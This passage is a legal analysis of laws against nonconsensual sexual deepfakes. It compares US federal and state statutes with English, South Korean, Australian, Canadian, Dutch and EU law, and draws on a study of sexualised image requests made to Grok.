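The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that the person appear "in whole or in part" in the image and that her face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic be "displayed in connection with" it. She is usually identifiable by her face, but "likeness" could cover a picture in which her features are slightly altered and people still recognise her. The Act gives a unique birthmark as an example of a distinguishing characteristic, and a tattoo would presumably count too.

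It is less clear whether a name makes someone identifiable. Suppose the man posts a nude body with no head and writes the coworker's full name underneath. The 2022 civil statute covers a person who is identifiable "from information displayed in connection with the visual depiction", which clearly includes a caption, and the DEFIANCE Act would keep that wording. The TAKE IT DOWN Act omits it. A prosecutor could argue that a name is a distinguishing characteristic, but the Act's examples are physical features, so a court might well disagree.

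Small changes to the post could alter the result. If he put her original holiday photo next to the headless nude, her face would be displayed in connection with it, which would probably solve the problem. If the body belonged to a stranger or came entirely from the software, he could argue that no part of the coworker appeared in the picture. He could make the same argument under the civil statute, which requires at least part of her body to appear. A face swap meets that requirement because her face is part of her body.

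### Hard cases and version 4

The table applies the definitions to seven pictures of the coworker. Except where noted, her face is visible and the picture looks like a photograph. A "yes" means only that the picture meets the definition, and a conviction would require much more.

| Picture | Digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Purported intimate image in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
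| Ordinary bikini | No | Probably not, because people wear bikinis in public |
| Opaque underwear | No | Yes |
| See-through swimsuit with nipples visible (version 4) | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Sexual pose, fully clothed | Probably not | Yes, if a reasonable person would consider it sexual and it is not ordinarily seen in public |
| Nude with an obvious flaw | Probably not | Possibly |
| Nude pencil drawing | No | No |
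| Headless nude with her name | Doubtful without another identifying feature | Possibly, if the caption makes it appear to be her |

In version 4, the picture looks real and the woman is recognisable, so whether it falls under the federal crime depends on whether her nipples are "uncovered". In ordinary English, they are covered by the fabric even though it hides nothing. A prosecutor could argue that transparent fabric doesn't meaningfully cover them. That argument has some force, because the image humiliates the woman almost as much as a nude would. But Congress did not expressly include transparent clothing, as Parliament did, and the rule of lenity also favours the defendant, so version 4 probably falls outside the federal crime.

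The prosecutor has a second argument if the swimsuit also shows the pubic area. Sexually explicit conduct includes "lascivious exhibition" of that area, and in a 1994 note in the U.S. Code, Congress declared that such an exhibition need not be nude or even show the outline of the body through clothing. This argument could also help with the clothed sexual pose. However, Congress was explaining laws on child pornography, and a court might hesitate to apply its explanation to pictures of adults. The argument also fails if only her breasts are visible, because the definition does not include breasts.

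In England, version 4 very likely qualifies, since the statute mentions transparent clothing and people do not ordinarily see women's nipples through swimsuits in public. Minnesota's list includes the breast, so a service that produced the picture could face liability there even if the man who posted it had committed no federal crime.

### What people asked Grok for

Pictures like version 4 are common. Fontana and colleagues used a language model to sort their 1,526 confirmed Grok conversations by type of request, and one conversation could belong to several types.

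| Type of request | Share of confirmed conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| Sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removal or more exposed skin | 42.2% |
| Change of pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| Different material or transparency | 14.7% |
| Enlarged body part | 10.3% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |

Most of these types, such as putting someone in a bunny suit, don't require showing any body part on the federal list. Even the 42.2% isn't a count of nudes, since that group includes a request to unbutton a denim shirt. Many of the images may therefore have been lawful to publish in the United States. The study can't show how many, because it classified users' requests, and an image can show more or less than the user asked for. Three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more types, so a user who asked for a new outfit might also have asked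 for nudity.

The researchers left "intimate" to the judgement of the people labelling the images rather than using a statutory definition. In the sample that all three researchers labelled, their agreement was good, at about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their disagreements included whether a picture was intimate at all. Only one person reviewed the full set of flagged conversations, to limit how many people saw disturbing material, so another reviewer might have confirmed a different number.

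The confirmed cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts were responsible for about a fifth of the cases. The popularity of particular outfits may therefore partly reflect those nine users' tastes.

On 14 January, X announced restrictions on editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. This rule was wider than the federal definition. The study began five weeks later and still found swimwear edits, so the restrictions did not stop all of them. They may have made such edits less common, but the study had no data from before the change.

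The study's most relevant figure for people like the coworker is that 22.7% of targets were classed as private individuals. It is also one of the least reliable, because the model was only 52% accurate at classifying targets' public roles. Human raters had trouble too, because a photo and a short profile often don't reveal whether someone is an office worker or sells content online. Fontana and colleagues call the 22.7% conservative, since the model may have put some private people in other groups. But it may also have labelled a woman private when she had a large following. The figure is good evidence that ordinary people are among the targets, but their true share could be higher or lower.

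### The case for a wider definition

Supporters of wider definitions focus on the harm an image does rather than on which body parts it shows. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, an article from January 2026, the Oxford researcher Fedorczyk defines sexual deepfakes by the deliberate sexualisation of someone's body without their consent. Her examples of Grok's output include women in underwear, bikinis, transparent clothes and sexualised poses. SWGfL, the charity that runs the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, also reports in *AI Abuse Using Grok Shows Why Legal Protections Have Completely Fallen Behind* that people suffer real and often traumatic distress even though the images are fake.

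A list of body parts is also easy to evade, since a user who knows it includes nipples can ask for a wet T-shirt instead. Fontana and colleagues found that people often sexualised pictures through small edits that would look harmless on their own, and they doubt that software that checks only for nudity or explicit words would catch most of these edits.

The objection is that "sexualised" is too vague for a criminal law. People need to know in advance what they can go to prison for, and they disagree about whether gym clothes, dance costumes and album covers are sexualised. The Grok study offers some evidence of this problem. Its three researchers had the same instructions but could not always agree on what was intimate, and jurors would probably agree no more often.

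Critics already consider the laws too loose. Miers argues that the TAKE IT DOWN Act could reach a satirical video of a politician in a compromising scene if it looked real enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) welcomes the law as a step in the right direction but criticizes its vagueness and loopholes.

Minnesota's ban is now the main test of how far an American state can go. In *nudify* (2026), Masnick calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad", though he thinks people should shun the apps and those who use them. His objection is stronger because the ban applies even if the person pictured consented. With a consent exception, the long list of body parts would cover far fewer harmless pictures. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, is reviewing the law, according to *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First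 Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026). Kosseff focuses instead on whether a company can be liable regardless of what it knew or intended.

Congress could cover version 4 without a word as open-ended as "sexualised" by copying the English rule on transparent clothing. That rule is about as precise as the existing list, and it would cover the see-through swimsuit but not ordinary bikinis. The clothed sexual pose is harder to cover this way, because English law relies there on what a reasonable person would consider sexual. An American court would probably find that test much more troubling in a criminal statute than the rule on transparent clothing.

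## Which acts are crimes, from making an image to threatening to share it

Even if a picture meets the legal definitions, whether there is a crime depends on what the man did with it. Someone who wants a fake nude of his coworker could do any of six things:

- make it with software
- request it, for example from a stranger on a forum who takes commissions
- possess a copy, whoever made it
- send it privately to particular people
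- publish it where anyone can see it
- threaten to share it

Every legal system in the table below punishes publishing a nonconsensual sexual deepfake, but their laws differ on other acts. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026), found that a smaller but growing number of countries also punish making or requesting one. Few punish merely possessing one of an adult.

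The table gives the maximum prison sentence for each act when the image shows an adult. Many offences also require proof of intent or harm. A dash means there is no specific offence, though general laws on blackmail or harassment may still apply.

| Legal system | Making | Requesting | Possessing | Sending privately | Publishing | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | – | – | – | Unsettled | 2 years | 18 months |
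| Texas | 1 year | – | – | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Florida | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, if he intends to promote it maliciously | 5 years, if malicious | 5 years, if malicious | – |
| England and Wales | 6 months | 6 months | – | 6 months, or 2 years with a sexual or hostile purpose | 6 months, or 2 years with a sexual or hostile purpose | 2 years |
| South Korea | 7 years | – | 3 years | 7 years | 7 years | Crime with a 1-year minimum |
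| Australia (federal) | – | – | – | 6 years, or 7 if he also made it | 6 years, or 7 if he also made it | – |
| Victoria | 3 years | – | – | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| South Australia | 2 years | – | – | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Netherlands | 1 year | – | 1 year | 2 years, if it counts as distribution | 2 years | – |
| Canada | – | – | – | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years, in some circumstances |
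| Ireland | – | – | – | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years |

The maximum penalty is a poor guide to the sentence a court will impose. In the first sentencing under Australia's federal deepfake law, the judge found that a man who had made and distributed explicit images of a teenage girl had no malicious motive, and did not send him to jail (IBTimes UK, *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail*, 2026).

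### What "publish" means in US federal law

Of the six acts, the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes only publishing a digital forgery through an online service and threatening to do so. For forgeries of adults, the maximum prison sentence is two years for publishing and 18 months for a threat. The maximum for threatening to publish a real intimate photo is two years. Anyone convicted of publishing, though not of threatening, must also pay restitution and give up property used for the crime, such as a phone.

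Version 1 of the coworker example, in which the man makes the nude image and keeps it, is therefore not a crime under the Act. He also does not commit the federal crime if he prints the picture and pins it to the office noticeboard, because he has not used an online service to publish it.

Version 2, in which he sends the image to three friends in a private chat, is much harder to classify because the U.S. Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that one dictionary meaning is "to make generally known", under which a court could decide that an email or direct message to one person is not publication. However, at least one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as a form of publishing. That case helps prosecutors only a little, because it concerned a different section of the Communications Act and the appeals court upheld the result for other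 reasons.

Prosecutors have a better argument based on the Act's exceptions, which protect people who disclose an image to a police officer, use one in medical treatment, or seek help after receiving one they did not want. These disclosures often go to a single person. If sending a picture to one person could never be publishing, Congress would have had little reason to exempt them. Prosecutors could add that in defamation law, "publication" has long meant communicating something to at least one person other than its subject.

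The man's lawyer could point to a different clause, under which a woman who disclosed an image to another individual has not by doing so consented to its publication. This suggests that disclosing and publishing differ. The 2022 civil statute on leaked images also defines "disclose" as to transfer, publish, distribute or make accessible, but Congress used only "publish" for the crime. If a court found "publish" ambiguous, the rule of lenity would favour the man.

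The exceptions seem to be the strongest evidence on either side, since courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. But Congress may have copied the exceptions from older laws about disclosure without thinking about private messages. Until a court rules, it will be unclear whether version 2 is a federal crime. A larger chat would make the prosecutor's case easier, because an image sent to 300 people is close to being generally known.

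In version 3, he posts the image on a public forum with the woman's name, which is publication under any reading of the Act. The prosecutor would still have to prove the Act's other elements, including lack of consent and either harm or intent to cause it.

The uncertainty also affects threats, because the crime is threatening to commit the publication offence. If he tells her that he will post the picture on a public forum unless she goes out with him, he is threatening to publish it. If he says he will send it to her brother, his lawyer could argue that sending it wouldn't be a crime under the Act, so threatening to send it isn't one either. He might still be guilty of extortion or harassment under other laws.

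### Texas and Florida

State law can fill some of these gaps, depending on the state. Some of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues counted cover only sharing, as Minnesota's deepfake law did at the time of the Minneapolis case.

Texas and Florida both make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake. In Texas, according to Bailie, someone who produces or distributes sexually explicit "deep fake media" without consent faces up to a year in prison. In Florida, someone who wilfully generates an altered sexual picture of an identifiable person faces up to five years. What the man in version 1 did could therefore be a minor crime in Texas and a serious one in Florida, without being a federal crime in either state.

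Florida also punishes soliciting such a picture, so a man could be guilty there if he paid someone else to make it. Its possession offence applies only to someone who intends to promote the picture maliciously, so it would not cover a friend who received the coworker's picture and simply kept it.

Texas punishes threats to produce an image as well as threats to distribute one, if the person making the threat intends to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate someone. Covering threats to produce an image is sensible, because a man can use an ordinary photo to frighten a woman before he has made anything, and with a nudify tool he could carry out the threat within minutes.

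### England and Wales

English law is much clearer about version 2. The *Online Safety Act 2023* created offences of sharing and threatening to share intimate images, which took effect on 31 January 2024. A person "shares" an image if he gives or shows it to another person by any means, or makes it available to them. Sending the image to three friends is clearly sharing, and so is showing it to someone on a phone in the pub.

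The basic sharing offence carries a maximum sentence of six months in prison. The maximum rises to two years if the man intended to alarm, distress or humiliate the woman, or shared the picture for his own or someone else's sexual gratification. If the court believed that the man in version 2 only meant to make his friends laugh, he could still be guilty of the basic offence. In version 3, the attached name would help to show that he wanted to humiliate her.

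Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the image exists or, if it does, that it is intimate. They must show that the man intended the woman, or someone who knows her, to fear he would carry out the threat, or was reckless about whether they would. The American Act doesn't expressly address threats about an image that the man has not made.

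#### Making and requesting

The creation offence in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* covers version 1. Prosecutors must prove that the man intentionally made the image, that the woman did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe she did. He has a defence if he proves that he had a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is six months, which would rise to 51 weeks if the government brought an older sentencing provision into force.

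The offence became law months before it took effect on 6 February 2026, so someone who made an image in January did not commit it. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's update, reports that some people had accused the government of delay and that the controversy over Grok prompted it to act.

Parliament created a separate offence of requesting an image, with the same maximum penalty. Someone can commit it by asking a particular person, posting an open request or accepting another person's offer to make the image. It applies even if nobody makes the image, and even if the person asked is in another country. A man in Leeds who commissions a fake from a forum user abroad could be guilty even if the user takes his money and sends nothing.

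The statute refers to requests directed to a person or available to people, which does not fit chatbots so neatly. A public reply asking Grok to undress a woman is available to people generally, but a prompt typed privately into software may fall outside the wording. Usually this won't matter, because once the software produces the picture, the user has probably created it. If the software refuses, however, the user may have committed no offence, because English law does not generally punish attempts to commit offences that only magistrates can try, and the creation offence is one of these.

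#### Time limits and what happens to the file

Prosecutors normally have to start a case that only magistrates can try within six months of the offence, which is too short when a woman may not learn about a private image for a year. Parliament extended the limit for making or requesting an image to three years from the offence, but prosecutors must also start within six months of having enough evidence.

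In July 2026, the basic sharing offence still had the ordinary time limit for prosecution, because the part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that would extend it had not yet taken effect. Suppose police find a nude image that a man made and an eight-month-old message in which he sent it to three friends, but cannot prove a sexual or hostile purpose. Under the ordinary limit, prosecutors could charge him with making the image but not with sending it.

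What happens to the file may matter more to the woman than a prison term of a few months. A court can take away the image and any device holding it, such as a phone, laptop or hard drive, according to the explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. That does not deal with copies stored online. Parliament has also approved orders requiring offenders to delete those copies, but these had not started by summer 2026 either.

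English law has no general offence of possessing a synthetic intimate image of an adult, so the three friends in version 2 could keep the picture without committing a crime. A prosecutor might argue that saving a copy amounts to creating one, since English courts have treated downloading an indecent photo of a child as "making" it. But the statute on adults uses "creates", and a court would probably give that word its ordinary meaning.

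#### The rest of the United Kingdom

These offences do not extend to Scotland or Northern Ireland. Bailie reports that the Scottish Government has consulted on similar offences of creating and requesting such images. Scottish Legal News' *Law Society backs ‘future-proofed’ law against deepfake pornography* reports that the Law Society of Scotland, the solicitors' professional body, has urged members of the Scottish Parliament to close gaps in the criminal law. In August 2026 Northern Ireland's justice minister planned to add offences of making, requesting, sharing and threatening to share sexual deepfakes to a bill before the Assembly.

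The UK government is also considering images that existing offences may not cover. On 2 December 2026 it opened an eight-week call for evidence on the misuse of women's images online. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), this includes images that are not intimate, such as an ordinary photo of a woman reposted with degrading comments. The government has not yet proposed a new offence for such misuse.

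### South Korea

South Korea punishes more of the people involved than any other country in the table. Making a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison. Until October 2024, prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute it, so someone who made one only for personal use was not guilty. Lawmakers removed that requirement after a wave of cases at universities and schools.

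They also made it a crime to possess, buy, save or view such an image. Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* gives the penalty as up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. In version 1, the man commits one crime by making the image and another by keeping it. In version 2, his friends could also commit a crime if they knowingly opened or saved the picture, as could forum users who knowingly viewed it in version 3.

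In May 2019, a university student combined the face of a woman in his department with a photo of a topless stranger and saved the result on his phone. By the end of 2020 he had 195 fakes, and still had them when investigators seized them on 16 December 2024. The appeal court acquitted him of possessing them because he had saved them before possession became a crime and prosecutors had not proved that he later did anything new to keep control of them.

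South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) overturned that decision in April 2026. It held that possession is a continuing offence, lasting from when a person knowingly acquires the image until he no longer controls it. The man could therefore be punished for the two months after the offence took effect on 16 October 2024, though not for the years before, even if the files had just stayed on his phone. The court sent the case back for a new decision. He also faced charges of distributing sexual images, so the case does not show how courts would treat someone whose only offence was keeping fakes.

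The ruling shows that a possession offence can cover images that a creation offence cannot. The student made his classmate's picture before South Korea had any specific deepfake offence, so a law against making one could not apply. In England, a man who made a fake of his coworker in 2025 and still keeps it has committed neither the creation offence nor a possession offence.

The Korean statute covers threats in a separate article. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024) translates the article's title as intimidation or compulsion using a "photograph and compilation", where a compilation is an edited or synthetic image. The article sets a minimum sentence of one year for intimidation, which is unusually strict compared with the other laws in the table.

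### Australia, Canada and Europe

In Australia, whether it is a crime to make a sexual deepfake and keep it depends on the state. The federal offence covers only transmitting one, which includes sending it to friends. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the person who transmits the image also made it. Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia punish making an image whether or not anyone shares it, according to Bailie. The New South Wales law covers both altered recordings of a real person and wholly generated ones meant to represent her. It also covers intimate audio, and its maximum sentence is three years.

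Canada has the longest maximum sentence in the table but covers fewer acts. Its Parliament recently extended the offence of distributing an intimate image to deepfakes, with a maximum of ten years when prosecutors use the more serious procedure. Canada has no specific offence of making one. The man in version 1 would therefore be less likely to be prosecuted in Canada than in England, even though the Canadian maximum for sharing is five times as long. Irish law also focuses on distribution and threats, and requires that the person intended to cause harm or was reckless about causing it.

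In the Netherlands, making or possessing a sexual image of someone without their knowledge or consent carries up to a year in prison, and distributing it carries up to two. All three versions of the coworker example could therefore be crimes there, though prosecutors might have to argue that a private chat counts as distribution.

#### The EU directive

The Dutch law goes beyond what the European Union requires. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and domestic violence sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own criminal law by 14 June 2027. The directive creates no offences itself, so until a country passes the necessary law, prosecutors there have to rely on existing offences.

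The directive requires countries to punish someone who makes or alters an image so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent. The conduct must also be likely to cause the person depicted serious harm. Countries must also punish threats to do this if they are made to force someone to do, accept or refrain from something. The maximum prison term for these offences must be at least one year.

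The directive does not require countries to punish the man in version 1, because publication is part of the offence. The offence may not cover version 2, since three friends in a private chat are not obviously the public. Version 3 fits better, although his lawyer might argue that a woman in a plain nude picture is not engaged in sexual activity. Countries may adopt broader laws, so even after the deadline, the woman's protection will depend on where in the EU she lives.

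### The argument for punishing the maker

Supporters of creation offences say that making the image already wrongs the person in it, that private copies often leak, and that sharing is hard to prove. These claims support different kinds of law.

#### The wrong to the woman

Campaigners have argued that the existence of such an image is enough to make someone feel vulnerable and violated, according to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*. The women in Minneapolis felt much the same, even though nobody had found evidence that their friend had shared the images.

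Those women knew about the images, but it is harder to explain what has happened to a woman who never finds out. Supporters can compare the maker to a voyeur who secretly films a neighbour undressing. Many countries punish the voyeur even if the neighbour never learns of the film, because he has taken a kind of access to her body that she had the right to refuse. A realistic fake gives its maker something similar, since it looks like a photograph of the woman naked to him and anyone else who sees it.

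The comparison is imperfect because the voyeur observes a real private moment, while the man in version 1 has learned nothing true about his coworker's body. His picture shows what software predicted. He could have imagined something similar without committing a crime, or drawn her naked in pencil. Critics worry that a creation offence comes close to punishing sexual fantasy, which is unpleasant for the woman if she hears about it but is a private matter.

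The best answer is that other people can find a file, copy it and mistake it for a real photo, which they can't do with a fantasy. The man's wife, a repair technician or someone who later buys his laptop could see it. This explains why the English offence covers realistic images but not drawings. But it also shifts the argument from the wrong of making the picture to the danger that someone else will see it. Some people can support the offence because of that danger alone, but those who think the man wrongs his coworker even if he deletes the file a minute later need the comparison with voyeurism to be sound.

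#### The risk of a leak

There is little evidence about how often private fakes leak. In the Minneapolis case, the maker's wife discovered them, but she was trying to help the women. The Korean student apparently kept his classmate's picture for more than five years, and it is unclear from the judgment whether it reached anyone else. We also can't estimate the rate from cases that come to light, because nobody complains about an image that stays hidden.

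Supporters' argument does not depend on a high rate of leaks, though, because a leak can be impossible to reverse and the woman gains nothing from the risk the man has imposed on her. Many legal systems similarly punish drunk driving, although most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. Calling the image "private" is also misleading if the man used an online nudify tool, because he has uploaded her photo to a company's computers and usually cannot know whether the company keeps the result.

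This reasoning supports a possession offence at least as strongly as a creation offence, because a copy on a friend's phone can leak as easily as the copy on the maker's. If preventing leaks is the main purpose, South Korea's law is more consistent than England's.

#### The difficulty of proving that he shared it

If only sharing is a crime, police may have the image, the computer and a man's confession that he made it, and still have no case. The women in Minneapolis faced this problem. Images shared in private chats are hard to find, since the friends who receive them have little reason to report the sender. If creating the image is also a crime, prosecutors can rely on evidence that he made it, which is more likely to exist than evidence that he shared it.

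Making or requesting a deepfake can still be hard to prove. If a man says that a stranger sent him the image, an English prosecutor must show that he made it or asked for it. The app's records might show whether he did, but the company may be abroad or may have deleted them. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, platform data and international borders can hinder British prosecutions even now that the offences exist. With a possession offence, prosecutors would not have to prove who made the image, but they would have to prove that he knew what it was.

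### Teenagers and phone searches

Many of the people a creation offence could catch are young. By 25 September 2024, South Korean police had identified 387 suspects in that year's deepfake cases, and 324 (83.7%) were teenagers, according to Star News Korea (2024). Police made that count before lawmakers removed the requirement that a maker intend to distribute the image. A law that also covers people who never meant to share what they made could bring more teenagers into the criminal courts, some of them for something they did once out of curiosity.

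The figure may overstate teenagers' share of all makers. It includes a month of intensive policing after public revelations about students, and a teenager who sends a fake to classmates may be easier to identify than an adult who keeps one private. Still, *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study of deepfake sex crimes in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province, also describes offenders and victims as concentrated among people in their teens and twenties.

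South Korea's prime minister drew the opposite conclusion to the law's critics. According to Asia Business Daily, he said that many teenage offenders did not realise how serious the crime was, and that curiosity was no reason to overlook it. That lack of awareness is a better argument for telling teenagers about the law than for long sentences, because someone who does not know that an act is a crime will not be deterred by the maximum sentence.

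In the United States and England, an offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults would make little difference to a 15-year-old who makes a sexual fake of a classmate the same age, because laws on sexual images of children can already apply to him, with much heavier penalties. The new offence would matter when he targets an adult, such as a teacher, which is probably not rare. Kim, in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, reports that only 288 (36.9%) of the 781 people who asked South Korea's national support centre for help with deepfakes between January and late August 2024 were minors.

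Legislators can limit the damage to young offenders without leaving those adults unprotected, for example by setting a low maximum sentence, as England does at six months. Youth courts can also impose supervision or education instead of custody. But even a light sentence can leave a teenager with a criminal record, so the harm to young offenders depends heavily on how often police and prosecutors choose a warning instead.

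Searches are a more difficult problem, because evidence that someone made an image is usually on his phone or computer, along with his messages, medical information and photographs of other people. Someone falsely accused could lose his privacy and be without his phone for months. If the law punishes more private acts, police will have to look through people's private lives more often to prove them.

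Supporters of a creation offence can reply that police already search phones to investigate sharing, and need grounds for suspicion first. In a case like the one in Minneapolis, the investigation would begin with a witness who had seen the files. This reply is fairly convincing when police are acting on a specific complaint. It would not justify scanning everyone's devices for possible fakes, but no creation offence requires that.

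South Korea's viewing offence is harder to defend on this ground. Someone can view an image without saving it, so the evidence may be his browsing history or messages from other people. He may also have opened a link without knowing what it led to. Prosecutors must show that he knew, but police may have to search his phone to find out. The coworker would gain some protection if her colleague's friends were afraid to open the picture. A law that stopped the colleague from making it would protect her more, and police would have to search one phone instead of four to enforce it.

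## Consent, intent, harm and free speech

To convict a man of publishing a fake nude of his coworker, an American prosecutor must prove that he published it, and also what he knew, that she had not consented, and that he intended or caused harm. These requirements determine which defenses can succeed and affect whether the law survives a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects much unpleasant speech.

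### What prosecutors must prove

For a digital forgery of an adult, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that:

- the defendant knowingly published it through an online service
- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts "in a public or commercial setting"
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern
- he intended the publication to cause harm, or it did harm her

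Congress did not define "knowingly". According to the Congressional Research Service, courts usually require evidence that the defendant actually knew what the material was, though they sometimes accept that he deliberately avoided finding out. Knowledge is easy to prove in version 3 of the coworker example, because the man who posted the picture also made it. It is harder to prove against a stranger who reposts the picture believing it is a real leaked photo, because he could say he did not knowingly publish a forgery. Prosecutors might charge him under the separate offence for real photos, but they would then have to show that he should have known the woman expected privacy during a moment that never happened.

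He may also have to know that she had not consented. In 1994 the Supreme Court read "knowingly" in a child pornography statute as covering the performer's age, although the grammar suggested otherwise. The Court presumes that Congress does not want to punish people who don't know the facts that make their conduct wrong, and a court would probably presume the same here.

The U.S. Congress defined consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. Silence is therefore not enough, nor is permission that someone got by lying about what they would post. Consent to making an image does not establish consent to publishing it. If a woman lets her boyfriend generate a nude of her for the two of them, he still needs her permission to put it online.

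Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm, with no minimum severity. A man who posts a deepfake to hurt a woman can be guilty even if she never sees it. If he meant no harm, prosecutors must show that she suffered some. Her reaction then becomes evidence, and she may have to describe her distress in court while his lawyer suggests she is exaggerating. Some state laws avoid this with a test of whether the disclosure would harm a reasonable person.

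The privacy test for real photos does not apply to forgeries. This helps the coworker, whose holiday photo may have been on a public page for years. But without that test, the law is somewhat harder to defend in court, because state judges had relied on privacy when they upheld similar laws on real photos.

### Sex workers and people who have posted nudes

The rule about voluntary exposure could cause trouble for anyone who has sold or posted nude pictures of herself, because it is unclear what a fake "depicts". A defence lawyer could argue that it depicts the woman's breasts, which she has already shown to paying subscribers, while a prosecutor could argue that it depicts a particular scene, which she never exposed because it never happened.

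The prosecutor's reading makes more sense. The rule would still have an effect under it, since a man who took a nude a woman had posted publicly and changed only the wallpaper would be depicting what she had exposed. The defence reading would allow someone to put an adult performer into a violent scene she would have refused to film, because she had filmed others. That is hard to reconcile with the care Congress took to separate one act of consent from another. However, the wording is loose enough for a defendant to invoke the rule of lenity.

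The exposure must also be voluntary and in a public or commercial setting. A nude that a woman sent privately to her boyfriend should not count against her, nor should a film that a trafficker forced her to make.

When a face swap puts a coworker's face on an adult performer's body, the coworker does not lose protection just because the performer once exposed that body, since the rule concerns exposure by the identifiable person. The performer has much less protection. Without her face, she may not be identifiable, and if a tattoo identifies her, the defendant can argue that she exposed her body commercially.

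### Sexual pleasure, jokes and "she wouldn't mind"

Legislators disagree about whether a man's motive should matter. Vermont's 2015 law on real images, quoted in Justia's *Vermont Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, requires "intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten, or coerce" the person shown. Illinois requires no such motive, so prosecutors need only show that the man intentionally shared an image he should have understood to be private, and that he knew or should have known the woman shown had not consented. Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas*, a summary of a brief by publishers' groups, states that the great majority of states with such laws required intent to harm. Bailie describes some countries abroad moving the other way, with new offences of creating deepfakes that depend on consent and require no proof of motive.

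Suppose the man in version 3 admits posting the picture and offers one of three excuses. The table shows how well each would probably work, assuming the picture meets the legal definition and prosecutors can prove everything else. The first two rows take wording written for real photos and apply it to a fake.

| Rule | He did it for sexual pleasure | It was a joke | He thought she wouldn't mind |
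|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm or harass, as in Vermont's 2015 law | Probably not guilty | Guilty if he meant to humiliate her | Probably not guilty |
| Knew or should have known she did not consent, as in Illinois | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless his mistake was reasonable |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Guilty if it harmed her | Guilty if it harmed her | Guilty if it harmed her |
| Ireland | Guilty if he was reckless about harming her | Guilty if he was reckless about harming her | Depends on whether he saw a risk of harm |
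| England and Wales | Guilty, with a higher maximum sentence | Guilty | Guilty unless he reasonably believed she consented |

The first excuse shows the main weakness of a law that requires malice. A man who posts the fake to a forum for sexual fantasies may sincerely hope that his coworker never finds out. His sexual motive could get him acquitted under a Vermont-style rule, while in England it raises his maximum sentence. In *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin*, discussed below, the Illinois Supreme Court observed that people share intimate images for profit, notoriety or entertainment, or for no particular reason, and that the only common factor is the lack of consent.

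If a man says he shared a sexual deepfake of a woman as a joke, jurors can still infer that he meant to humiliate her if the joke depends on her embarrassment. He has a better defence under a rule like Vermont's if he showed the picture only to friends who did not know her, to demonstrate what the software could do. Under the federal Act, joking would be no defence if she found out and was distressed.

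A man who says he thought a woman wouldn't mind him posting a sexual deepfake of her admits that he never asked. The federal definition of consent requires her affirmative authorisation, so he knew he did not have it, even if he honestly expected her to laugh. But if she had told him to "post whatever you like" while they were looking at AI pictures of her, he might persuade a jury that he mistook this for permission.

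The case for requiring malice concerns publishers more than men who make deepfakes for pleasure. In the Minnesota case, booksellers, publishers and press photographers argued that people should not become criminals for publishing an image merely because they were careless about whether its subject had agreed. A photo editor with an old picture may have no way to check. The argument is weak for someone who makes a fake nude from a colleague's holiday photo, since he knows where the image came from, but stronger for someone who reposts it. Legislators could protect reposters by requiring proof that they knew the subject had not agreed or ignored an obvious risk that she had not, without excusing makers who acted for pleasure.

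### Why state courts upheld laws on real photos

American governments can punish a few traditional categories of speech, such as defamation, fraud, obscenity, true threats and speech that is part of another crime. Other laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail that test, but the Congressional Research Service counts six states whose highest courts have upheld laws on real intimate images, most of them under strict scrutiny: Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont. The Texas decision is not binding.

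The facts of the Illinois case make the law look harsh. Bethany Austin's fiancé was exchanging messages with a neighbour, and the neighbour's nude photos appeared on Austin's iPad through an account she shared with him. After the couple broke up, he told friends and relatives that Austin was crazy and had stopped cooking and doing chores. She sent a letter giving her side, with the messages and four of the photos attached, and Illinois charged her with a felony.

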